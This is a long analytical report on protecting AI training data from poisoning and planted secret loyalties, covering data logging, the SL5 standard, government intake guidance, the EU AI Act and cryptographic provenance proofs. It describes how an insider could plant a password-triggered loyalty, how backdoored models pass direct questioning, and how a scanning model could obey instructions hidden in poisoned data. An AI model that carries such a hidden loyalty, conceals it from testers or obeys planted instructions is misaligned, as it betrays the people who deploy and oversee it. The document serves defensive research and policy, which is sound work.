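Davidson himself suggests an attack that might defeat Plan A's filters. An insider copies the model halfway through training and fine-tunes the copy to be loyal to them. They then calculate how its weights differ from the original's:

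Δ = *w*(loyal copy) − *w*(original)

Finally, they search for harmless-looking examples that push the original's weights in the direction of Δ when the lab trains on them. This would deliberately produce the kind of effect that Cloud and colleagues found in lists of numbers. Davidson proposes it as an experiment, so it is unknown whether it would work for something as complex as a secret loyalty. If it did, reading the examples probably wouldn't reveal the problem, but the log would show that someone had created them halfway through the run, and the lab could refuse any data that lacked a good explanation.

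### Do defenders have the advantage?

Banerjee (2026) is more hopeful. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, largely because somebody has to plant them.

Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can automate AI research and then have the AI do the work, because training a loyalty into a model would probably be too hard for one person. They would have to tell the AI what they wanted in fairly plain language, so a lab could catch them by monitoring its employees' chats with its models. This would help against a careless employee, but an attacker could write the poisoned examples at home with an open-weight model, and Banerjee notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring.

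He also points out that few people are worth testing for as principals. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as senior officials of certain governments and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. A lab could test a model for loyalty to each of them, but a model whose loyalty is triggered by a password could pass every test, much as most of Draganov and colleagues' backdoored models went undetected under direct questioning. These tests also don't apply to Davidson's example of a password that removes safety rules, because that backdoor has no principal.

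Timing also makes the attack harder. If the attacker poisons the data in month nine of a year-long training run, three more months of ordinary training might remove the loyalty. Banerjee therefore thinks the attacker would also have to teach the model to resist later training. They could avoid this by poisoning the data at the very end, but companies keep updating their models after release, so it is hard to know when training will end.

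Banerjee's best argument is that a lab has to catch each attacker only once. It can fire an employee who plants a loyalty in a model, then retrain it with much more confidence. Nothing similar works for accidental misalignment, which may come back in the next run. Banerjee admits that the argument is weaker for governments, which are hard to shut out of a network. However, the lab has to find out who added the poisoned data and what else they added, and under Plan B it has no record of either.

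Banerjee and Davidson therefore disagree less than they seem to. Banerjee claims only that secret loyalties are the easier of two hard problems. He says the advantages he cites help only if labs do the monitoring, logging and security work, and he isn't confident that they do.

### What developers and the SL5 standard say

Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies were still at Plan C, though he gave no evidence about any particular company.

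Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls this threat "deliberately engineered misalignment" and concludes that the risk is low. Its safeguards for models in internal use include automated monitoring, isolated environments for training and testing, protection of model weights, and reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. A pull request review could catch someone who tampered with the program that removes duplicates, but not an employee who edited the solutions directly, if the data is stored outside the code repository. The *Risk Report* also acknowledges that misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. A loyalty activated by a password would be an example.

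*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what much stronger protection would involve. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand operations by the most capable states, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to a billion dollars. Contributors to the March 2026 draft include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

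The draft requires labs to hold outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening has cleared it, and to have people review what the screening flags, or at least a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. They therefore want labs to record which version of a detector screened which data, so that labs can scan the data again when detectors improve.

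The protection of data that is already inside depends more on each lab's own choices. The draft requires two people to approve certain actions and emphasises those that involve protected models or their encryption keys, but it lets each lab decide which other actions need two approvers. A lab that followed Banerjee and Aarne would include changes to training datasets. It could also rotate the approvers, which the US government guidance behind this rule suggests doing to make collusion harder.

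The draft also requires labs to test and sign all code before it runs on the systems that hold the model weights, including those used for training. Elsewhere on the network, AI models can run research experiments in confined environments with code that no human has fully reviewed. The draft leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to a later version. So a lab that lets agents produce training data in those experiments would need its own rules for admitting that data to the training pipeline.

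### What the record would cost

Banerjee and Aarne's warning of "major storage bottlenecks" refers to a much larger record than a log of the data. To prove how a model was trained, a lab could save the weights at every training step, along with that step's data and several other values. For a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, one snapshot takes up 2 terabytes, so the weights alone would take up 200,000 terabytes over 100,000 steps.

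Keeping the training text takes far less space. Ten trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes. A lab that kept ten versions of the text, one for each stage of processing, would need 400 terabytes, or 0.2 percent of the space for the snapshots. At a gigabyte per second, one computer could hash the 40 terabytes again in about 11 hours. Images and video would need much more space, but storing text doesn't take enough space to be a good reason to avoid Plan A.

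The demand on people's time is harder to avoid. If employees make 200 manual changes to datasets a day and each review takes ten minutes, the lab needs about four full-time reviewers, and everyone who submits a change has to wait. Banerjee and Aarne write that many of their measures slow research enough to keep companies from adopting them, and they call for versions that slow it less.

A lab could reduce the delay by exempting small experiments and requiring approvals only for data that will go into important models. The exemption would have to end once somebody wanted to use an experimental model to write training data, because that model could pass on whatever it learned in the experiment. Logging and hashing can run automatically, so the lab could apply them to everything from the start and add approvals later. If it delayed the logging, it couldn't go back and record what went into the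 models it had already trained.

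## Government guidance on admitting outside data

The SL5 draft is for labs that expect attacks from the most capable states. Many more organisations train or fine-tune models on outside data with far smaller budgets. Government agencies have published two documents that these organisations can use.

Six agencies wrote *AI Data Security* in May 2025: the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as American defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Some of the advice is also for companies that build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt.

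The other document, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations*, is originally Australian. NCSC-NZ and agencies from Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US co-signed the March 2026 edition. Its intended readers range from organisations that only supply the data for an outsourced system to those that develop their own. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), a separate summary of changes, lists the main additions to the earlier Australian version as advice on quarantining data, testing models' performance, assessing the whole supply chain and revising risk management.

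Both documents are advisory. The 2026 edition lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and includes a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice.

The 2026 edition also includes a case study reporting that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The case study links to *AI Data Security*, which explains how such attacks work and calls them viable threats but describes no incidents. Its other evidence is unnamed research from 2025. This is a poor basis for judging how common attacks are, but the precautions make sense even if attacks are rare.

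### From supplier to training run

Neither document sets out one complete procedure, but their advice fits together in this order:

1. The lab chooses a reputable source. It examines a supplier's security before signing a contract, and the contract includes audit rights and a duty to report incidents.
2. The supplier certifies that its data is "free from known compromised data".
3. The lab puts the delivery on isolated computers, away from its internal systems.
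4. Automated tools scan the data for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The lab also checks that the data is what it ordered and corrects obvious errors.
5. The lab signs the dataset as it admits it.
6. The data goes into a database with a signed record of changes. If someone crops an image, the cropped version becomes a new entry and the original stays.
7. When a training run opens the database, software verifies the database's certificate.
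8. If that check fails, the lab aborts the run and audits the whole database for changes.

The quarantine and scanning steps come from the 2026 edition, and most of the rest from the NSA and its partners.

Isolation protects the lab's computers more than its model. Poisoned text doesn't affect a model until training, so it could be stored safely on any disk, but a dataset can also contain programs. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that opening a file in pickle, a Python format, can run code. On an isolated machine, that code can't reach anything important. Isolation also helps if the scanner is a language model. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that a model can mistake text in poisoned data for an instruction, and a scanner that followed such an instruction might approve the whole delivery.

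Signing data on admission gives the lab its own reference point. The lab needs one because most outside data arrives without a useful signature, and a supplier's signature no longer matches once the lab has cleaned the data.

The advice on certificates from the NSA and its partners is imprecise. A certificate normally links a public key to its owner's name, so verifying one shows that the training software has reached the right database, but not whether an employee has replaced files in it. The agencies clearly want to detect such changes, since they call for an audit when the check fails. A lab therefore has to check the database's contents as well.

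An append-only ledger, which the agencies recommend, makes part of this easy. In the usual design, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

*h*(*n*) = hash[*h*(*n* − 1), entry *n*]

A change to any old entry changes every later fingerprint. The training software can recompute the chain and compare the last fingerprint with a signed copy stored elsewhere. It then has to hash the data files and compare the hashes with the entries.

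Checking files only at the start leaves another gap, because a large training run can last for months and the software reads the data a piece at a time. A check on the first day would miss a file replaced in week three. The lab can close this gap by hashing each file again as the software loads it. For a run that reads 40 terabytes of text once over 90 days, this means hashing only about 5 megabytes a second, which one computer can easily do.

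### Four deliveries in one week

Suppose a lab is fine-tuning an assistant that answers questions about medicines. In one week, the lab receives 40,000 user-rated chats with its current assistant and 5,000 dialogues written by a supplier's pharmacists. It also downloads a public dataset of 300,000 questions and answers that a university collected from health forums, and generates 20,000 dialogues with another company's open-weight model. The table shows the procedure applied to all four datasets, with invented results.

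| Step | Internal logs | Partner's dialogues | Public dataset | Synthetic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the source | Only one source exists | Lab compares three suppliers | University is reputable, forum users are anonymous | Lab chooses the generator |
| Certificate | No supplier to ask | Supplier signs | University declines | Generator's publisher offers none |
| Isolation | Guidance doesn't clearly require it | Nothing happens | Contains malware in a loading script | Guidance doesn't clearly require it |
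| Scan and test | Finds 200 new accounts praising one brand | Finds 90 copied dialogues | Finds the malware and 4,000 advertisements | Finds nothing |
| Sign, store, re-check | Detects later changes | Detects later changes | Detects later changes | Detects later changes |
| Still unknown | Whether the other ratings are honest | Who wrote each dialogue | Who wrote the posts, and why | Which traits the generator passed on |

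A lab could easily skip two steps for its internal logs. The quarantine advice covers "externally sourced data", and a lab may not think of its own logs that way even though outside users wrote half the text. The NSA and its partners are stricter and want user feedback handled as securely as other training data. The lab in the example scanned its logs anyway and caught a clumsy campaign, but it would probably have missed one in which 200 established users each praised the brand once, months apart.

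The logs may also sit in an editable database for six months before the lab admits them, so the lab should sign each day's logs at midnight.

Certification works best for the partner's dialogues, because a company can sign the statement and the lab can enforce it through a contract. The lab can also check the supplier's signed manifest on arrival. But suppose the supplier learns in May that one pharmacist had rented out their account. The certificate it signed in March was true at the time, and it didn't cover who wrote the dialogues. The duty to report incidents is more useful here because the supplier must tell the lab, which can then remove that account's dialogues if the delivery identifies authors.

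Isolating the public dataset prevented real damage. The files matched the university's published hashes, so the lab knows it has what the university released, including the malware. If the dataset had been a list of links, the lab would have had to compare each downloaded file with a hash. The agencies want curators to certify, as best they can, that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate when they publish it. The university can't honestly do this for 300,000 posts by strangers, and its refusal is more informative than a careless certification would have been.

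The certificate for the synthetic set needs to cover the model that generated it rather than the dialogues. The NSA and its partners want developers of foundation models to give assurances about the data they used, and advise caution with any model that lacks those assurances. The clean scan can't rule out hidden preferences like the owl teacher's, so the lab still needs its own record of how the dialogues were generated.

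Three weeks later, the training software finds that twelve of the partner's files don't match their entries. The lab stops before training anything, compares the files with the originals, and finds that an engineer had corrected spelling mistakes directly in the files. Most failed checks will probably have a cause like this, and the danger is that staff get used to overriding them. If the engineer had saved the corrections as new entries, the run would have started on time.

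### What a supplier can honestly certify

Because of the word "known", a supplier can sign the certificate without checking its data, which greatly reduces the certificate's value. Suppose one supplier has experts read a tenth of its dialogues. They remove three that give dangerous advice about doses, but the supplier now suspects there are more and hesitates to sign. A competitor reads none of its dialogues, knows of no problem and signs the same day. A lab choosing between them by certificate would pick the competitor.

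The certificate still stops an honest supplier from quietly selling data it knows is bad, and it may help the lab recover its money if a dishonest supplier does so. It gives hardly any information about undiscovered attacks, which matter most for backdoors.

A better certificate would describe what the supplier did. Similarly, the NSA and its partners suggest that curators and developers of foundation models should ideally attest to their filtering methods and provide test results as evidence. The supplier of the pharmacists' dialogues could state how many dialogues its experts read, how they chose them, what they found and how many planted errors they caught. The lab could then estimate how many errors the experts missed, and the careful supplier would look better than its competitor.

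### Scanning without a reliable scanner

Scanning has to be the main check on data that nobody can trace, but it is the vaguest step in the guidance. According to the NSA and its partners, prescribing precise methods for filtering training data is currently impractical, and filtering is "a best-effort endeavor". Ten months later, the 2026 edition told organisations to test quarantined data for poisoning and admit it only after verifying "a base level of security". It doesn't define that level, so two labs could follow the advice and admit very different data.

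The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, which removes examples that differ statistically from the rest. This method is suited to catching malware, spam and gibberish, but it did poorly against the Phantom Transfer attack, whose poisoned examples were ordinary good answers.

The guidance also offers a rule for telling an attack from data drift, the gradual change in a system's inputs after release. Slow changes in performance suggest drift, and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule could mislead people about backdoors, which leave ordinary performance unchanged.

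Both documents also suggest a more promising approach, ensemble methods, in which developers train several models on different data and compare them. The lab with four deliveries could train one model on everything and four more that each leave out one delivery. If the synthetic set favoured one brand of painkiller, every model except the one trained without that set would tend to favour the brand too. The lab would then know which delivery to investigate, even if no single dialogue looked suspicious.

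Training an ensemble this way takes five fine-tuning runs instead of one, and NCSC-NZ and its partners accept that ensembles may not be practical for lower-risk systems. The comparison also works only if the lab asks the models about painkillers, and it would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### Organisations that cannot vet the web

The NSA and its partners advise organisations to avoid crawled data they can't check. This is impractical for frontier developers but reasonable for the organisations the guidance was mainly written for. A water company that wants a model to answer questions about its pumps has manuals and maintenance records, so it doesn't need a web crawl.

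The water company will probably start from somebody else's foundation model, though, and the developer almost certainly trained that model on a crawl. The company is therefore exposed to the crawl's risks even if it never downloads a web page. The agencies recognise this and tell organisations to ask for assurances about the model's training data. But filtering is best-effort, so the developer can't guarantee that the crawl contained no poison. Avoiding crawled data in its own training still removes one opportunity for an attacker and lets the company spend its limited time on data it can check.

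### Two other lists of controls

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends protecting mixture weights, which the intake procedure does not cover. These weights set how much of the training text comes from each source. In the coalition's example, 80 percent comes from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. If an insider raised the forum share from 5 to 20 percent, the model would train on each post about four times as often, but every hash would still match because no file would have changed. The coalition therefore wants developers to record the weights cryptographically and to keep a manifest of each data source's version, origin, checksums and processing.

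RAND, an American research institute, published a broader set of controls with Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues' *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (2026). RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* contains the design-phase controls, which include verifying datasets with hashes, checksums and signatures. RAND lists this verification as a defence against data poisoning, but it detects only changes made after the hashes, checksums or signatures were created.

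RAND lists five controls specifically for data in the design phase: monitoring, encryption in storage, encryption in transit, access limits based on security clearance, and homomorphic encryption, which lets software compute on data without decrypting it. All five concern who can see or reach the data. RAND doesn't match any of them to data poisoning, and the design-phase list includes neither quarantine nor supplier certificates. An organisation that used only this list could protect a dataset from unauthorised access without detecting that it was poisoned.

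### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding and mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device, to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. "Where appropriate", the protections must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components.

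This provision doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and it postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Rules | Main duty concerning training data | Apply from |
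|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Document the data and publish a summary | 2 August 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | Data governance and protection against poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Data governance and protection against poisoning | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Developers of high-risk systems therefore have little official detail on which measures against poisoning would be "appropriate".

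Article 10, on data governance, will apply to high-risk systems from the same dates. Developers will need suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, for recording its origin and for finding biases. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The article doesn't mention poisoning, hashes or signatures. A lab could meet the requirements on origin and preparation largely with the records from the intake procedure, but it could also meet them with a spreadsheet that anyone can edit.

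Developers of general-purpose models already have duties, though much less explicit ones, under Annex XI of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Their technical documentation must cover where the data came from, how they obtained, selected and filtered it, and what they did to detect unsuitable sources. The annex sets no minimum standard for these checks. The public sees only the summary of training data, which Scannell, Moore and Keaveny call "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail" (*AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, 2025).

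The Act also requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). That clause doesn't name training data. A regulator could argue that protecting a model requires protecting the data it learns from, but the wording leaves that open to dispute. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the EU's voluntary code does mention training data, and gives filtering and cleaning it as an example of a safety measure that may be appropriate.

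The clearest legal duty will therefore fall on companies that often can't inspect most of the data. From December 2027, a company that sells hiring software built on another developer's model will have to consider whether an attacker poisoned that model, but only the developer can examine the original web crawl. The company will have to ask the developer for evidence, and the Act is less clear about whether the developer must have checked for poisoning.

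## Cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on

A company that asks a developer for evidence about training data may receive only a document it can't check. Researchers have proposed replacing such documents with evidence that software can verify, sometimes without revealing the data or the model's weights. Some proposals need only hashes and signatures, which labs could use today. More ambitious proposals try to prove mathematically how a dataset shaped a model.

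### A hash tree for a million records

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, condenses a whole dataset into one hash. Suppose a supplier has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records. The supplier's software hashes each record, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs, and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until, after 20 rounds, a single hash remains, called the root. The supplier signs the root and publishes it.

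To show later that one record was in the dataset, the supplier sends the record and 20 hashes. The verifier hashes the record, joins the result to the first of the 20, which is the hash of the record's neighbour, and hashes the pair. They join that result to the second hash, which covers the neighbouring pair, hash again, and repeat this for the remaining hashes. If the final result matches the signed root, the record was in the dataset.

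At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. A manifest with a hash for every record would take up about 34 megabytes. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, because:

hashes needed = log₂(number of records)

The supplier doesn't have to reveal any other record, although someone could guess a short one, such as a yes-or-no answer, and check whether its hash matches. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual remedy of mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing it. The result is a commitment, a short value that commits the supplier to the data without revealing it.

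A hash tree doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on the records. For that, somebody has to connect the root to the model.

### An admission gate for signed claims

A signed statement is the least resource-intensive way to link a model to its training data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a check that every dataset, model or software package must pass before a lab uses it. The producer supplies an attestation, a signed statement that describes how the item was made and identifies the item by its hash. For a model, the attestation includes the versions and hashes of the training datasets, the training code, the main settings and the software environment.

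The lab's gate first checks the file format and refuses unsafe ways of opening the file. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the file for malicious code. If the lab has a tool that watches programs as they run, the gate can use those results too. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the file and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a format that can run code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists possible fixes, such as a signature or a safer format. If the model then tries to contact an outside server during an isolated trial run, the gate blocks the model.

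A valid attestation proves that the holder of a certain key made certain claims about a file with a certain hash, not that the claims are true. A supplier could sign a false list of training datasets, and the gate would accept it unless another check failed.

The gate is only a proposal. Tan and colleagues have not tested any models or measured the gate's overhead, but they plan to measure delays, false alarms and the share of attack steps it catches. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors can pass and that the scheme depends on producers signing their work. A lab could require signatures from its suppliers, but a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything from the open web.

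### ZKPROV and the authorised dataset

An outsider who wants to verify what a model was trained on may not be allowed to see the data. For example, a hospital might let a company fine-tune a model on patient records, and doctors who use the model might want proof that it was trained on those records. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) proposes a system for this based on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

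To make such a proof, software turns the statement into equations between secret numbers and publishes commitments to those numbers. It then has to answer a random challenge. The challenge works because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the challenge is one of *p* possible points, then:

*P*(a false equation passes) ≤ *d*/*p*

ZKPROV uses a *p* of about 2²⁵⁴, so even for a degree of one million, the chance of cheating on the equations without being caught is less than one in 10⁷⁰. The value of the proof therefore depends on which statement the equations express.

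The parties are an authority that owns the data (here the hospital), a provider that trains and runs the model, and a user. The system works like this:

1. The hospital builds a hash tree from the dataset and signs the root together with a description, such as the patients' illness and age group.
2. The provider checks the signature and fine-tunes a base model on the dataset. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones in each layer to get the differences, Δ*W*.
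3. The provider publishes commitments to the signature, the description and the differences. It also computes a fingerprint of each layer's change, *B* = Σ Δ*W*ₖ*v*ₖ, where the numbers *v*ₖ come from a hash that the provider can't steer towards a chosen value.
4. When a user asks a question, the provider returns an answer and a proof.
5. The user's software checks the proof against the commitments and the hospital's public key.

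The proof shows that the hospital signed the description and root, that the provider computed the fingerprints correctly, that the differences equal the new weights minus the old ones, and that the proof belongs to this question and answer.

These four facts don't show that the new weights came from the hospital's data. They would all still be true if a dishonest provider accepted the signed dataset, fine-tuned the model on forum posts instead, and computed the differences and fingerprints in the same way. Namazi and colleagues write that a valid proof rules this out, but their security proof covers forged signatures and false arithmetic, not training on other data. A valid ZKPROV proof also doesn't establish that the model produced the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with separate proofs of training and of the model's answers, but leave this for future work.

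The paper reports tests of the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. On a laptop, making a proof took 0.84 seconds for 8 layers and 1.45 seconds for 32, and checking it took about a second or less. But the paper's comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds for making a proof, without explaining the difference. The times for 16 and 32 layers also match, to a hundredth of a millisecond, the times for two and three datasets with 8 layers. Somebody should repeat the measurements before anyone relies on them.

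### Proving every step of a fine-tuning run

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) tries to close the gap in ZKPROV by proving the training itself. The trainer has to convince a verifier, such as a customer or regulator. A third party can act as notary by recording the commitments before training starts.

The trainer first commits to the dataset (as the root of a hash tree), the starting weights, and a policy listing the data sources, licences, training settings and limits on certain kinds of data. It then draws batches of examples from the dataset. If the data isn't sensitive, a public seed determines the batches, so the verifier can work out which examples the trainer used. Otherwise the trainer keeps the choice secret and proves only that every example belongs to the tree.

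For each training step, the trainer's software proves that it calculated the change in the weights correctly. Each proof contains a hash of the weights before and after the step, so the trainer can't leave a step out. Finally, the software combines all the proofs into one, which establishes this statement:

*Starting from the declared weights, the declared training procedure, applied to examples from the committed dataset and within the declared limits, produces the released weights.*

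This is much stronger than what ZKPROV proves. It rules out an employee adding twenty extra solutions to the fine-tuning run after the trainer has committed to the dataset. An internal log can reveal the same change, but only to people who trust the log.

The proof allows small rounding errors because exact arithmetic would be too slow to prove. Akgül and colleagues limit the error at each step, but a dishonest trainer might push thousands of small errors in the same direction. They say such attempts fail because the system enforces the limit at every step, but errors within the limit could still add up.

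The limits on data depend on labels. In one policy, each pass through the data may include at most 600 items tagged as medical. The system can prove that the trainer obeyed this limit, but a medical record that the supplier tagged as general doesn't count toward it.

Akgül and colleagues trained only small LoRA add-ons. On a server with several powerful graphics processors, proving each training step took 16.8 seconds with a rank-8 add-on and 31.2 seconds with a rank-16 one. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop, and the proof was 4 to 6 megabytes. Their main dataset had 200,000 examples in batches of 64, so one pass takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps one after another at rank 8 would take nearly 15 hours.

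The paper names neither the base model nor its size, so these figures can't show what a larger model would require. The times are also surprisingly short. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one step for a small image-recognition network, which is more than 50 times as long. LoRA reduces the number of weights that change, but every step still runs the text through the whole model. Akgül and colleagues conclude that verifiable fine-tuning is feasible today, but this needs independent confirmation. They don't claim that it is practical when all the weights change, and they didn't attempt pre-training.

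The proof doesn't cover where the starting weights came from, so it would still be valid if an attacker had poisoned the base model's web crawl.

### Cheaper proofs of less

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove how the finished model performs instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the parts of the calculation they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover the training data, and the auditor's questions, like other tests of finished models, could easily miss a backdoor.

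*OVIG* (2026) keeps the commitments to the dataset and starting model but has a committee check the training by replaying it. This avoids the computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, but the committee needs access to the data. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, using an enclave to run the software that chose and recorded the data added only 3 to 6 percent to the running time. With an enclave, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker, and Namazi and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from enclaves through side effects of the computation.

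### Content credentials on media files

Images and videos can carry content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and history in a format from the industry group C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity). These records can include the camera or AI system that made the file and any later edits. A hash ties the record to the file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to add content credentials was a Leica released in October 2023. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends their use to training datasets and models.

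A developer could use credentials to choose photos from known cameras or to leave out AI-generated images, but the credentials are often gone by the time a crawler collects the file. Screenshots, most uploads and conversion to another format remove them. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora on eight large platforms, and all eight removed its credentials.

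Platforms can also read a credential and show a label without keeping the record. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested platforms' labelling with more than 200 AI-generated images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent of them, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Some of the files had no credentials. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* adds that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, although both companies used the C2PA format.

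If a web designer crops a photo in a program that supports credentials, the program can add the crop to the photo's history and sign the new version. Other programs may drop the credential or leave one that no longer matches the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends adding an invisible watermark with an identification number that software can use to find a copy of the lost credential online. The watermark survives ordinary uploads much better than the attached credential does, but a skilled attacker can still remove it.

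California's AI Transparency Act may help because, according to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms to keep such records where technically feasible from January 2027. The state revised the law again in September 2026. Among other changes, it now covers AI providers with fewer than a million users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

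Even when a file keeps its provenance credentials, they can be misleading. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that approved checking tools sometimes disagree about the same image and may accept keys that their owners have revoked. In one case, someone got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid.

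The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google phone without invalidating the signature, because the phone leaves the location outside the protected part of the file. A model trained on such photos to recognise places could learn false locations. Credentials can expire as well. An unchanged image from an official project in Arizona passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. A lab that uses credentials should therefore check them on arrival and sign its own record of the result.

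Credentials help little with text because, as Young and colleagues note, the format works only for documents that can hold them, such as PDFs and Office files. A missing credential doesn't indicate fraud, since most legitimate files have none.

### A poisoned dataset with valid proofs

All these systems can work correctly on a poisoned dataset. In the example of the ten thousand programming problems, suppose an engineer has put security holes in 20 of the solutions. An authorised supplier that hasn't noticed the holes could build a hash tree and sign the root, and the lab could then fine-tune a model on the problems.

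| Check | Result | What it establishes about the 20 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Hash tree | Passes | They are in the dataset that the supplier signed |
| Admission gate | Passes, unless a scan recognises the holes | The supplier made certain claims about the dataset |
| ZKPROV | Passes | The supplier authorised the dataset that contains them |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Passes | If they were in the declared batches, the model trained on them |

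Verifiable fine-tuning gives the strongest guarantee of what a model was trained on, but if the data is poisoned, it only confirms that the model was trained on it. Similarly, a camera will sign a photo of a staged scene. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes more generally that a signature can't reveal events nobody recorded or establish that a scene is true.

Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority is honest, but in this example an honest authority still signs bad data. The authority would also have to be good at detecting poisoned data, and no cryptographic proof can give it that ability.

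### Responsibility, substitution and tracing

Defenders of these systems can argue that proofs are useful even when they don't detect poison, because they establish who is responsible for it. Suppose the lab finds one of the security holes in June, and the supplier insists that its solutions were clean in March and that the lab must have changed them. The lab can show an independent expert the bad solution and 14 hashes that connect it to the root the supplier signed. For ten thousand problems, those hashes total 448 bytes, and the expert doesn't need to see the other 9,999. The supplier would have to admit that it signed the bad solution or argue that someone stole its key. The lab can identify the engineer from this evidence only if the supplier included the author's name in each record before hashing.

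Proofs also prevent later substitution. Once the root is public, the supplier can't repair the 20 solutions and present the new version as the original. If the lab proved its fine-tuning, it can't tell customers that it trained on a cleaned version either. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that attestations stop anyone from attaching claims about one model to another. An ordinary signed delivery already protects the lab from a supplier that swaps files, so proofs mainly help outsiders who never see the data.

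The greatest benefit may be tracing which models a poisoned dataset has affected. As with the ancestry records for synthetic data, the lab can search its models' attestations for the dataset's root and list every model trained on it, and every later model built on those. Tan and colleagues expect such records to make investigations faster and more reliable. The search will miss any copy of the 20 solutions in another dataset, because that dataset has a different root. To find those copies, the lab would have to search for the hashes of the individual solutions, and these won't match copies that have been reformatted.

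Secrecy makes poisoned data harder to trace. ZKPROV hides the dataset's root and description from users, so a doctor who hears that a dataset was poisoned can't tell whether the model was trained on it and has to ask the provider. Verifiable fine-tuning makes the root public, although it can hide which examples the trainer used.

A lab can get most of these benefits from hash trees and signed attestations, which require very little computing. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computing mainly when the customer doesn't trust the lab and isn't allowed to see the data. Even then, the customer should check whether the proof covers the training itself or only a signature on the dataset.
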